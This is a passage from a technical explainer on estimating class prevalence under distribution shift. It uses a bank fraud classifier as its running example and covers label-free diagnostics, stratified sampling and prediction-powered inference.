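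Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A disease causes symptoms, so patients with the disease should have similar symptoms, and therefore similar scores, whether it is common or rare. A comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, so readers should judge the same words the same way in any collection. Even then, the calibration curve can change, because two kinds of comment can share a score but differ in how often readers find them toxic. If one kind becomes more common, the curve moves, just as the fraud rate of unflagged payments did.

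Neither assumption is obviously right for the bank, because fraud and the details of a payment affect each other. A thief with a stolen card buys things that are easy to resell, so fraud affects what is bought. But a shop with weak security checks attracts thieves, so where a payment is made also affects the risk of fraud.

To see what a wrong choice costs, Wu and Resnick simulated populations in which they knew which property was stable. Each had 20,000 cases, with up to 2,000 labels from the source population:

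| Stable property | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate if score distributions are stable | Estimate if the calibration curve is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with a weak classifier. The wrong one made the estimate worse by 3 to 7 points with a strong classifier and by 36 to 65 points with a weak one. A better classifier therefore reduces the error from a mistaken assumption, because the estimate depends less on the assumption when the scores nearly determine each case's class.

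One study used scores from Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. It had labels for about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. For late 2022, Twitter's estimated rate was higher than Reddit's if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, and lower if the score distributions of toxic and non-toxic comments were assumed to be stable instead. The estimates under the two assumptions differed by much more than the sampling error.

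When Perspective began to give much lower scores in May 2022, Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the same labelled comments, and the results favoured the calibration curve. The averaged probabilities barely changed, while the other method showed a sudden fall in toxicity that probably never happened. Wu and Resnick recommend running two independent classifiers under each assumption and choosing the assumption under which the classifiers agree.

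### How the methods have done in tests

Landesberg and Narayan compared averaging with the adjusted count on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and estimated how often the first answer won. When the labelled pairs had the same balance of wins as the rest, averaging had a typical error of 0.009, against 0.032 for the adjusted count. They then created label shift by changing the balance in the labelled pairs only, to test the claim by Lee and colleagues that the adjusted count withstands it.

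The results supported the claim. The true share of wins was about 0.51. With 30% wins among the labelled pairs, the averaged estimate was 0.14 too low, and with 70% it was 0.14 too high. In both cases, the error was about 70% of the gap between the true share and the share in the labelled data. The adjusted count's bias stayed below 0.007 throughout. This is strong evidence about label shift, but the test did not change the mix of answers within each class, which would have made the adjusted count less accurate.

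Estimates are also pulled towards the labelled data when one calibration is used for many different counts. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a database match a written description. Across all descriptions, the summed probabilities were 1.01 times the actual number of matches. The ratio was 2.26 for descriptions that matched under 1% of records and 0.90 for those that matched over 20%. The developers tried correcting this with EM, but it overcorrected in both directions, and they left it out.

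González and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with the Amazon reviews described earlier. They trained each method on 5,000 reviews and tested it on samples of 500, and repeated this many times. To create covariate shift, they changed the share of book reviews as against reviews of electronics. These are the average errors, in percentage points, of four of their six methods when half of the training reviews were favourable:

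| Share of book reviews in the test | Favourable reviews in the test | Raw count | Adjusted count | Averaged probabilities | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Same as in training | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 points higher | 50% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 points higher | 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| All books, after training on none | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
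| All books, after training on none | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

Averaging did best whenever the prevalence stayed at 50%, including after the complete switch from electronics to books, but it did badly when the prevalence changed too. When the mix changed moderately and the prevalence also changed, EM and the adjusted count were much better. After the complete switch, overlap was poor. All four methods in the table were then more than 20 points off when the prevalence rose to 75%, but only 3 to 13 points off when it fell to 25%.

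The 75% rows are not pure covariate shift, because González and colleagues set the share of favourable reviews separately from the mix of products. In the bank's example, the change of mix itself raises the prevalence, and averaging suits that situation. So the table shows what happens when the prevalence changes for a reason that the inputs do not capture, but not that averaging fails whenever the prevalence changes.

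They also changed the mix within one class, by adding or removing only favourable book reviews. The corrections then became less accurate, and could make the estimate worse than the raw count. The raw count became more accurate, but only because two errors happened to partly cancel. With few favourable book reviews, it would normally have overstated the share of favourable reviews. But most of the remaining favourable reviews were of electronics, and the classifier missed more of those, which offset part of the overstatement.

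To test concept shift, González and colleagues changed how many stars a review needed to count as favourable, so the same text could have different labels in training and testing. All six methods got worse as the definitions moved apart, and none could detect the change. Some errors again cancelled by chance. In the bank example, the new customers might make 60% of their payments online as before, but thieves abroad might also have found a way to attack shops, raising the share of shop payments that are fraudulent from 0.5% to 5%. The true prevalence would then be 8.3%, but reweighting would still give 6.5%. González and colleagues know of no method designed for this case, and expect any such method to need new labelled examples.

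## Checks that need no labels

The bank's staff can run some checks before anyone investigates a new payment. None can be conclusive, because the same payments could come from populations with different fraud rates. But some results fit one explanation of the 12% flag rate much better than another. It makes sense to look first for faults that are easy to find and fix.

### Data faults

The first check is to compare the share of missing values or filler codes, the typical size of the numbers, and the list of categories in each column with those in the training data. A median amount 100 times the training median suggests that the amounts are in cents instead of euros.

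Duplicate records can also raise the flag rate on their own. Suppose the foreign bank stores every retry as a new payment, and unusual payments often fail at first, so each payment that the classifier flags appears four times and every other payment appears once. If the classifier flags 12% of records, it has flagged only 3.3% of distinct payments.

The columns alone may not reveal a fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes cancellations more likely. It may also fall because a failed table lookup fills in zeros, which tells us nothing about the customers. The paper tests two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Reweighting the old labelled customers to match the new data assumes that the customers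 changed. Matching each new record to an old customer and copying that customer's label assumes that only the recording changed. The average errors in the F1 score were:

| What really changed | Assume no change in F1 | Assume the customers changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A lookup failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

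Each method did better than assuming no change only when its own assumption was right. To find out which assumption holds, the bank can check the logs of the systems that prepare the data. These may record whether each lookup succeeded, when a system last refreshed a value and which version of the code produced it. A jump in failed lookups is evidence of a fault, whatever the customers are like.

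The size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect. In a simulation with five faults, the customer profile lookup failed for a substantial share of customers in one week, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed payment-method code did more damage.

The bank can measure the effect by reproducing the fault in its labelled data. If 60% of the foreign records are missing the shop type, it can blank that column in a random 60% of its home payments and run the classifier again. Suppose the home flag rate rises from 1.79% to 6.5%. The home fraud rate has not changed, so if the classifier still catches 80% of frauds, the fault has raised the false positive rate f from 1% to 5.8%. The same fault may do more or less damage abroad, where the payments differ.

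If the bank has repaired any data errors it found and the flag rate is still 12%, bad data are a less likely explanation for the jump, but this does not show that the jump is real.

### Telling the two populations apart

The bank can train a second classifier to guess whether a payment comes from home or abroad:

1. Take equal numbers of home and foreign payments, ignore the fraud labels, and label each payment with its population.
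2. Remove columns that give the answer away, such as the bank's identification number.
3. Train the classifier on half of these payments.
4. On the other half, measure how often it scores a random foreign payment above a random home one. This figure is the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.
5. List the features it relies on most.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends checking this classifier too. For example, its average predicted probability of "foreign" should match the share of foreign payments.

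A high AUC is common and gives little information about fraud. In *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020), Pan, Pham and colleagues at Uber trained such classifiers to separate training data from later data. The AUC was 98% to 100% on six of seven public data sets, and 100% on Uber's rider records from different dates.

Card payments differ from day to day. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell apart each pair of days in three months of Belgian payments made in shops, using 20,000 payments per day. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost exactly: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A bank that compared a Tuesday at home with a Sunday abroad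 would find a large shift even if payments in the two countries were otherwise alike.

Some shifts are too slight to matter. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports a statistically significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the difference did not harm the digit classifier.

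So the useful result is the list of features, compared with those that produce the flags. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) does this by training the second classifier on the fraud classifier's feature attributions instead of on the raw data. An attribution is the part of a prediction that a method credits to one feature. A feature that the fraud classifier ignores has an attribution of zero, so a shift in it doesn't affect the comparison.

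Attributions can also reveal changes that tests on individual features miss. In one simulation, two features became correlated while their individual distributions stayed the same. Tests on each feature detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

If billing address, currency and language best separate the bank's two populations and also account for most of the extra score on flagged foreign payments, the classifier is probably relying on a shortcut. This suggests that the difference in predicted fraud rates is an artefact. If the extra score comes from behaviour that looks suspicious in any country, such as ten attempts on one card within a minute, a real difference in fraud is more likely. Neither result is proof, because thieves may prefer foreign cards and travellers may retry a card when they have trouble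 with a payment terminal.

The bank also has labels for the home payments that look most foreign. If the classifier wrongly flagged 215 of the 1,950 genuine payments in that group, its false positive rate there is 11%, close to the 11.3% that would explain the whole jump.

### The shape of the scores

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of detecting a shift and found that comparing the distributions of the existing classifier's own scores was the most sensitive overall. The bank can do this by plotting one histogram of fraud scores for its home payments and another for the new payments. Spikes, a second peak or a pile-up at one value suggest the faults and network behaviour described earlier.

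The lower half of the histogram is informative too, although nobody investigates those payments. In the bell-curve example, half of the genuine payments at home score below a certain value, and almost no frauds do. If fraud had risen to 13.9% and the scores of genuine payments had not changed, 43% of the new payments would score below that value. If fraud were still 1% and the scores of genuine payments had all risen enough to give a 12% flag rate, only 13% would.

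A large drop at the low end is a sign of an artefact, since more fraud cannot change how genuine payments score. An unchanged low end is weaker evidence of a real rise in fraud, because it would also occur if one small group of genuine customers were falsely flagged and everyone else scored as usual.

### Splitting the jump by segment

A segment is a group of payments that share some recorded property. The earlier example of shop and online payments had flag rates at home of 0.86% in shops and 19.4% online. Suppose the bank now finds this:

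| | Share at home | Share abroad | Flag rate at home | Flag rate abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | 95% | 75% | 0.86% | 8% |
| Online | 5% | 25% | 19.4% | 24% |
| All payments | 100% | 100% | 1.79% | 12% |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Apply the home flag rates to the foreign mix: 0.75 × 0.86% + 0.25 × 19.4% = 5.5%.
2. Subtract the home flag rate: 5.5% − 1.79% = 3.7 points. This is the mix effect, the rise that would have happened if each segment's flag rate had stayed the same.
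3. Subtract the 5.5% from the actual flag rate: 12% − 5.5% = 6.5 points. This is the within-segment effect.

The split depends a little on the order of the steps. Starting from the foreign flag rates gives 3.2 points for the mix and 7.0 within segments, so the bank should not give much weight to a half-point difference.

A mix effect can reflect a real difference in prevalence. If shop and online payments are as risky abroad as at home (0.5% and 10.5% fraudulent), the new mix has a fraud prevalence of 3.0%. Of the 3.7 points, 1.6 would then be real frauds and 2.1 false flags.

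Shops account for 5.4 points of the 6.5-point within-segment effect, so the bank should look there next. The classifier is unchanged and gives identical payments identical scores, so shop payments abroad must differ from those at home in some way that the word "shop" does not capture. With finer segments, more of the within-segment effect becomes a mix effect, and the aim is to find the division that explains it.

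Suppose nearly all the extra flags in shops come from petrol stations, which in that country reserve €150 before the customer fills the tank. Such a reservation isn't fraud, so the flags are an artefact. If the extra flags come instead from 40 shops out of 6,000, and the same cards soon appear in distant cities, criminals may have copied the cards in those shops. A rise spread evenly over every kind of shop, hour and amount suggests that all the scores have shifted. Segments can show where the extra flags are, but not whether a flagged payment is fraudulent.

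### Negative controls

A negative control is a group that should contain almost no positives, so nearly every flag in it is false. The share of the group that is flagged directly measures f, the false positive rate, in the new population, with no need to label cases.

The bank could test the classifier on card payments to the tax office, since thieves rarely use stolen cards to pay tax. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of these payments at home, the same rate as for genuine payments in general, but flags 450 out of 5,000 abroad, or 9%. Even if 1% of the payments abroad were fraudulent, real frauds would account for less than one of the nine percentage points.

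If f is 9% for all genuine payments abroad and the true positive rate t is still 80%, the prevalence is (12 − 9)/(80 − 9), or 4.2%. Sampling error in the 9% gives a range from about 3.1% to 5.3%. If t could also be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the range is 2.7% to 9.1%. The analyst's earlier guess that f was between 1% and 10% gave a range of 2.5% to 22.4%, so using 5,000 unlabelled payments has removed most of the upper end of that range.

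If the classifier had flagged 1.1% of the tax payments instead, the bank would have good reason to think f was unchanged, and the estimate would be 13.8%.

The weak point is the assumption that f is the same for tax payments as for all genuine payments. Tax payments are mostly online and of an unusual size, so the petrol-station problem would never appear among them. The bank should therefore use several different kinds of control, perhaps adding payments at school canteens. If the classifier flagged 9% of payments in one control and 2% in another, f would depend on the kind of payment. Using those two figures as limits for f, with t at 80%, gives a prevalence between 4.2% and 12.8%.

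There must also be a reason other than the classifier's scores to believe that the control group is free of positives. Payments that the classifier scores as safe would be useless as a control. To check a detector of fake scientific papers, someone might use papers from the early 2000s, on the grounds that few were fake then.

### Retrained models and different models

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The bank can train its classifier five times with different random choices and run all five versions on the new payments. If they all flag about 1.8% of payments at home but 4%, 9%, 12%, 19% and 31% abroad, the training data do not determine how to treat the new payments, and the 12% depended partly on the random choices made in training.

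Similar flag rates would be less informative, because models can share errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that two models' errors become less correlated as their training methods diverge, and are least correlated when the models learn from different data sets. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that image classifiers with different designs trained on the same data shared more errors than classifiers with the same design trained on different data. A likely reason is that flexible models find the same shortcuts in the same data.

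Banks use random forests and XGBoost, two popular ways of combining decision trees. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained both, along with other kinds of model, on one table of house prices, and the errors of these two were strongly correlated. A bank that checked its XGBoost flags with a random forest trained on the same payments would learn little about whether the flags were right.

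Language models also make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. These rates were at least about double the paper's baselines, and more accurate models shared more errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fraud detection has only two labels, so two models that are both wrong about a payment always agree.

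A better second model uses different features and, if possible, different training data. The bank might build one from the timing of payments and the device used, leaving out the customer's address and the shop. Suppose this model also catches 80% of frauds at home and flags 12% of the new payments. The useful number is then the share of payments that both models flag.

If 13.9% of payments are fraudulent and each model misses 20% of frauds, the two models' misses cover at most 40% of frauds. So both models flag at least 60% of frauds, or about 8% of all payments. If only 1% of payments are fraudulent and the models make their false flags independently, about 1.9% of payments are flagged by both. An overlap near 1.9% would rule out a 13.9% fraud rate, as long as both models still catch 80% of frauds abroad.

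An overlap of 9% would not show that the flags are correct, because two models can share a source of false flags even when their features look different. For example, the hour of a payment and the device used may both reflect where the customer lives.

The bank can also retrain its classifier without the features that best separate the two populations. When Pan and colleagues did this with Uber's model, cutting it from 309 features to 281, it ranked later customers better. If the share flagged abroad falls from 12% to 2.5% while the retrained model catches about as many frauds at home, most of the jump in the flag rate depended on features that mark people as foreign.

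### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some researchers have tried to go further and predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. If they succeeded, the bank could get the prevalence from the result. A classifier's error rate e is the share of cases it gets wrong, which consists of missed frauds and false flags: e = (1 − t)π + f(1 − π). Subtracting this from the flag-rate equation removes f:

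r − e = (2t − 1)π, so π = (r − e)/(2t − 1)

If the classifier flags 12% of the population and its true positive rate t is 80%, an error rate of 3.6% implies a prevalence of 13.9%, and an error rate of 11.4% implies a prevalence of 1%. Each percentage point by which the predicted accuracy is wrong shifts the estimated prevalence by about 1.7 points.

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, works like this:

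1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled source data. The bank's classifier is right on 98.81% of home payments.
2. Find the confidence level that 98.81% of home payments exceed. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer.
3. Count the share of new payments that exceed the same level. That share is the predicted accuracy.

If 95% of the new payments exceed the level, the predicted error rate is 5% and the prevalence is 11.7%. The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness still holds for the new payments. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues prove that it does when a shortcut feature becomes more or less reliable. They also show that the method underestimates the error rate if the range of the genuinely informative feature shrinks.

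In their experiments, the average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variations of the ImageNet photographs, and 7 to 18 points when the new images showed kinds of object that belonged to a familiar class but had never appeared in training. Other methods did worse there, with errors mostly above 20 points. An unfamiliar group of customers resembles the second case, and even a 7-point error in the accuracy would move the bank's estimate by about 12 points.

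Disagreement between models can also be used to estimate error without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. This roughly held for many shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But when Garg and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews by new reviewers, its estimate was off by 18 points, while average thresholded confidence was off by 1.6.

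In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) take many networks and plot how often each pair agrees on the target data against how often it agrees on the source data. In many data sets the points lie on a straight line once the ends of the scale are stretched, and plotting the networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives nearly the same line. The analyst can then use the agreement line to estimate a network's target accuracy from its known source accuracy.

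On data sets with a clear line, the predictions were within about 2 points of the true values on average. Tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras showed no clear line, so the analyst can at least see that the method may be unreliable there. The two lines match only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models, so the method does not suit the tree models that many fraud teams use.

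Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set they checked whether a method put the models in the right order of accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that the order tends to be backwards. They called a method effective above 0.7:

| Shift | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | Effective methods, out of ten |
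|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with added noise or blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Blond men, in a task where most blond people in training were women | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

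Artificially damaged images, which earlier studies relied on most, were the easiest case. The methods failed on groups for which the training data contained a misleading shortcut. Yu and colleagues suggest that models make confident errors on these groups, such as classifying blond men as not blond after learning to associate blond hair with women. When the researchers split one image collection by category, without any such shortcut, the methods worked about as well as usual.

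A fraud classifier that treats a foreign address as suspicious makes the same kind of mistake. Average thresholded confidence would count its confident false flags as correct, and models that shared the shortcut would agree on them. Ranking models by accuracy is also easier than predicting one model's accuracy to within a percentage point. The benchmark has 27 image datasets and two text datasets, but no tabular data like a bank's.

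Some methods reward a classifier for spreading its predictions over all the classes, which is a problem when positives are rare. At home, a good fraud classifier puts about 98% of payments in one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found that combining spread with confidence usually works best, but warn that it may fail when the classes are very unequal in size. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate the F1 score. This deals with the imbalance but still relies on confidence carrying over to the new population.

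### Which results carry weight

On its own, the source-versus-target classifier shows only that the two populations differ, which the bank knew when it bought a foreign bank. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* makes a similar point about monitoring in general, since measures of drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

Some checks can test a predicted base rate without labels from the new population. A negative control, which is a set of cases known to contain no fraud, measures how often the classifier raises false flags. These could explain a high predicted rate. Copying a fault from the new data into labelled data measures that fault's effect on the classifier. If two models flag mostly different cases, the fraud rate can't be high unless one of them has stopped catching frauds.

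Results count for more when a single mistake could not have produced all of them. Agreement among retrained models, a high predicted accuracy and an unchanged top feature can all come from one shortcut in the training data, so together they are worth little more than any one of them. These combinations are more informative:

| Combination of results | Best reading of the jump |
|---|---|
| Flags rise in several unlike controls, about as much as overall, and a model without the features that mark customers as foreign flags about 2% | Mostly an artefact |
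| Flags stay near 1% in several unlike controls, the low end of the histogram is as expected, the usual and stricter thresholds imply the same prevalence, and a model with other features and training data flags mostly the same payments | Mostly a real difference |
| Flags rise in the controls, but clearly less than overall | Probably both; use the controls' false positive rate in the adjusted count |
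| Flags stay near 1% in the controls, but a model with other features flags mostly different payments | Undecided |

The result in the second row could be an artefact only if some genuine customers were absent from every control, scored like fraudsters at both thresholds, and looked suspicious to a model trained on other data. That is possible, but it would take several coincidences. In the last row, one of the models may be flagging a kind of genuine payment that no control covers, or each may be catching frauds that the other misses. Finding out which would require investigating a few of the payments on which the models disagree.

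## Labelling a sample from the new population

A small number of investigations can settle much of what the checks without labels leave open. Suppose the bank picks 50 payments at random from the 12,000 that its classifier flagged, and its analysts find out which were fraudulent, for example by calling the cardholders. The three explanations of the 12% flag rate predict very different results:

| Explanation | Prevalence | Precision | Frauds expected among 50 flagged payments | Range in about 95% of samples |
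|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates unchanged | 13.9% | 93% | 46 | 43 to 49 |
| Both changed | 5% | 33% | 17 | 10 to 23 |
| Prevalence unchanged | 1% | 6.7% | 3 | 0 to 7 |

The ranges do not overlap, so 50 labels are enough to tell these explanations apart. The comparison does not assume any type of shift, only that the analysts choose the 50 payments at random and label them correctly. If they chose the 50 highest-scoring payments instead, they would probably find more frauds than in a random sample of flagged payments.

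### The payments that the classifier did not flag

The 50 labels provide no information about the other 88,000 payments. Criminals abroad might use a method that wasn't in the classifier's training data, so fraud could be common even if most flags are false.

The bank draws random samples of 150 flagged payments and 150 unflagged ones. The analysts find 10 frauds in the flagged sample and none in the other. Flagged payments are 12% of the total, so they contribute 12% × 10/150, or 0.8 percentage points, to the prevalence.

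The unflagged payments seem to contribute nothing, but 150 genuine payments do not prove that all 88,000 are genuine. The usual way to set a limit is the rule of three:

1. If a share p of the unflagged payments is fraudulent, a random one is genuine with probability 1 − p, and all 150 are genuine with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰.
2. Find the p that makes this probability 5%. Any larger p would make a sample without fraud a rarer event than that.
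3. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So 150p is about 3, and p is about 3/150, or 2%.

If a random sample of n cases contains no positives, the 95% upper limit on the share of positives is about 3/n. Since 88% of the payments are unflagged, positives among them could add as much as 1.8 percentage points to the base rate, more than twice what the flagged payments contribute.

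The flagged part, estimated from 10 frauds, is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 points. The bank's estimate is therefore 0.8%, with a cautious upper limit of about 3.2%. That rules out both 13.9% and 5%, but it doesn't show whether fraud abroad is rarer than at home or three times as common. To cut the upper limit on the unflagged part from 1.8 points to 0.2, the analysts would need 1,320 unflagged payments without a single fraud. They probably wouldn't get them, because even at a prevalence of 1%, a sample of that size would contain about three frauds that the classifier had missed.

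### Combining the two groups

Statisticians call such groups strata, and the calculation above is a stratified estimate:

estimated prevalence = W₁p₁ + W₀p₀

Here W₁ and W₀ are the shares of all payments that are flagged and unflagged, and p₁ and p₀ are the fractions of the flagged and unflagged samples that are fraudulent. The weights matter because the bank sampled flagged payments at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Without them, 10 frauds among 300 labelled payments would give an estimated prevalence of 3.3%.

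The same distortion affects the error rates. The false positive rate f would be 140 out of 290, or 48%, if read straight from the sample, but it is 11.3% after weighting. Wu and Resnick warn against this mistake, but they recommend sampling more heavily where the classifier's scores suggest positives, because this gives a tighter estimate from the same number of labels.

The variance of the estimate follows from the formula. The share of frauds in a random sample of n₁ flagged payments has variance p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁. Multiplying the share by W₁ multiplies its variance by W₁². The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

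variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀

With a fixed number of labels, the best split is the one where an extra label would reduce the variance equally in either group. An extra label reduces a group's term by about W²p(1 − p)/n², so n should be proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). This is called Neyman allocation. For the bank it gives:

| True prevalence abroad | Best share of labels for flagged payments | Labels for a margin of ±0.5 points | Labels for the same margin in a simple random sample |
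|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 790 | 1,520 |
| 5% | 38% | 3,450 | 7,300 |
| 13.9% | 17% | 5,260 | 18,420 |

In every row, most labels should go to payments the classifier did not flag, although a fraud team would naturally look at the flagged ones. There are seven times as many unflagged payments, so the same error in their fraud rate shifts the overall estimate more.

Using a poor classifier to stratify the sample makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide the final labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point in proposing stratified samples for reports under the EU's law on online platforms.

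The best split depends on fraud rates the bank doesn't know yet. The bank could estimate them from a pilot sample, but if the pilot found no fraud among 150 unflagged payments, the formula would assign no further labels to that group, even though most of the uncertainty is there.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, which compared ways of allocating a limited number of human judgements among AI-written answers that already had automatic scores. One rule gave more labels to groups of answers where the scores implied more uncertainty. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by as much as half, but raised it by 72% for another. The automatic scores implied that that system's top-scoring answers were almost certainly right, so the rule cut their labels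 from 25 to five, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler design that divides the cases into score bands and labels each band in proportion to its size. In eight tests on people's preferences between answers, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. Proportional labelling suits the bank less well because positives may be rare among its payments. At a prevalence of 1%, it would reduce the variance by only 4% compared with a simple random sample, whereas the best split would nearly halve it. Giving two-thirds of the labels to unflagged payments is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the variance within 12% of the lowest possible in all three rows of the table.

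In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, using early labels to decide where later ones go made the estimates more accurate, but the ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes the labelled cases are a simple random sample, perhaps because the bank drew them before it thought about strata. The flags on all the other payments can still make the estimate more precise, through a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the analysts label 1,000 of the 100,000 new payments, chosen at random:

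1. Find the flag rate on the unlabelled payments, which is 12%.
2. Compare flags with labels in the sample. The classifier flagged 130 payments (13%) and the analysts found 11 frauds (1.1%), so the flags overstate fraud by 11.9 points.
3. Subtract the overstatement from the flag rate: 12% − 11.9% = 0.1%.

As a formula, with r for the flag rate on unlabelled payments, r_L for the flag rate in the labelled sample and y_L for the share of frauds in that sample:

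estimated prevalence = r + (y_L − r_L)

The formula is right on average over many samples, whatever the classifier's errors. But 0.1% is a poor estimate here, and the 1.1% from the labels alone is better. By chance, the flag rate was one percentage point higher in the sample than in the rest of the population. Nearly all flags are false, so this difference has little to do with fraud, yet the formula subtracts all of it from the 1.1%.

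Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ, on the part that comes from the flags:

estimated prevalence = y_L + λ(r − r_L)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels. The best λ is the covariance between flags and labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the flags, where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. The covariance measures how strongly flags and frauds tend to occur together. If 9 of the 11 frauds were flagged, λ is about 0.07, and the estimate is 1.1% − 0.07 × 1 point, or 1.03%.

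How much the flags help depends on which explanation is true. These are the 95% margins, in percentage points, for 1,000 labels:

| True prevalence abroad | Labels alone | Original formula (λ = 1) | Tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9% | ±2.15 | ±1.19 | ±1.17 |
| 5% | ±1.35 | ±1.82 | ±1.19 |
| 1% | ±0.62 | ±1.99 | ±0.60 |

If the classifier works as well abroad as at home, using its flags nearly halves the margin of error. If the jump comes from false flags, the original formula more than triples the margin, while the tuned version gives about the same margin as the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the tuned version is never less precise than the labels alone. In their tests, it matched the original formula when predictions were very accurate, as in a count of spiral galaxies among 1.4 million images, and relied on the labels when predictions were noisy.

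A bank can work out in advance how many labels the predictions will save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. For a yes-or-no flag, R² depends only on the prevalence, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. R² is 35% for the bank's classifier at home. Abroad, it would be 71% if the prevalence were 13.9% and the error rates were unchanged, but 4% if only false flags had increased.

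By the same calculation, the bank would need about 1,540 random labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fraud rate abroad is 2% rather than 1%. It would need about 1,400 if it also used a classifier that catches 80% of frauds and flags 12% of payments.

Prediction-powered inference and stratified sampling use the same information, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. After Liu and colleagues divided the answers into ten score bands, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For the bank's rare frauds, the choice of which payments to label matters more than the formula applied afterwards.

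### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

The foreign bank may already have labels for payments that it chose to investigate. Say it checked 20% of payments above €1,000 and 1% of the rest:

| | Payments | Labelled | Frauds found | Payments that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 5 |
| Up to €1,000 | 95,000 | 950 | 7 | 100 |

The raw share is 67 frauds in 1,950 labels, or 3.4%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability gives an estimated 60 × 5 + 7 × 100 = 1,000 frauds, or 1% of the population.

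Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) combine these weights with prediction-powered inference in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They apply the weights to both the labels and the flags in the labelled sample, then correct with the flag rate of the whole population, again using a tuned λ. In large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the weighted labels alone.

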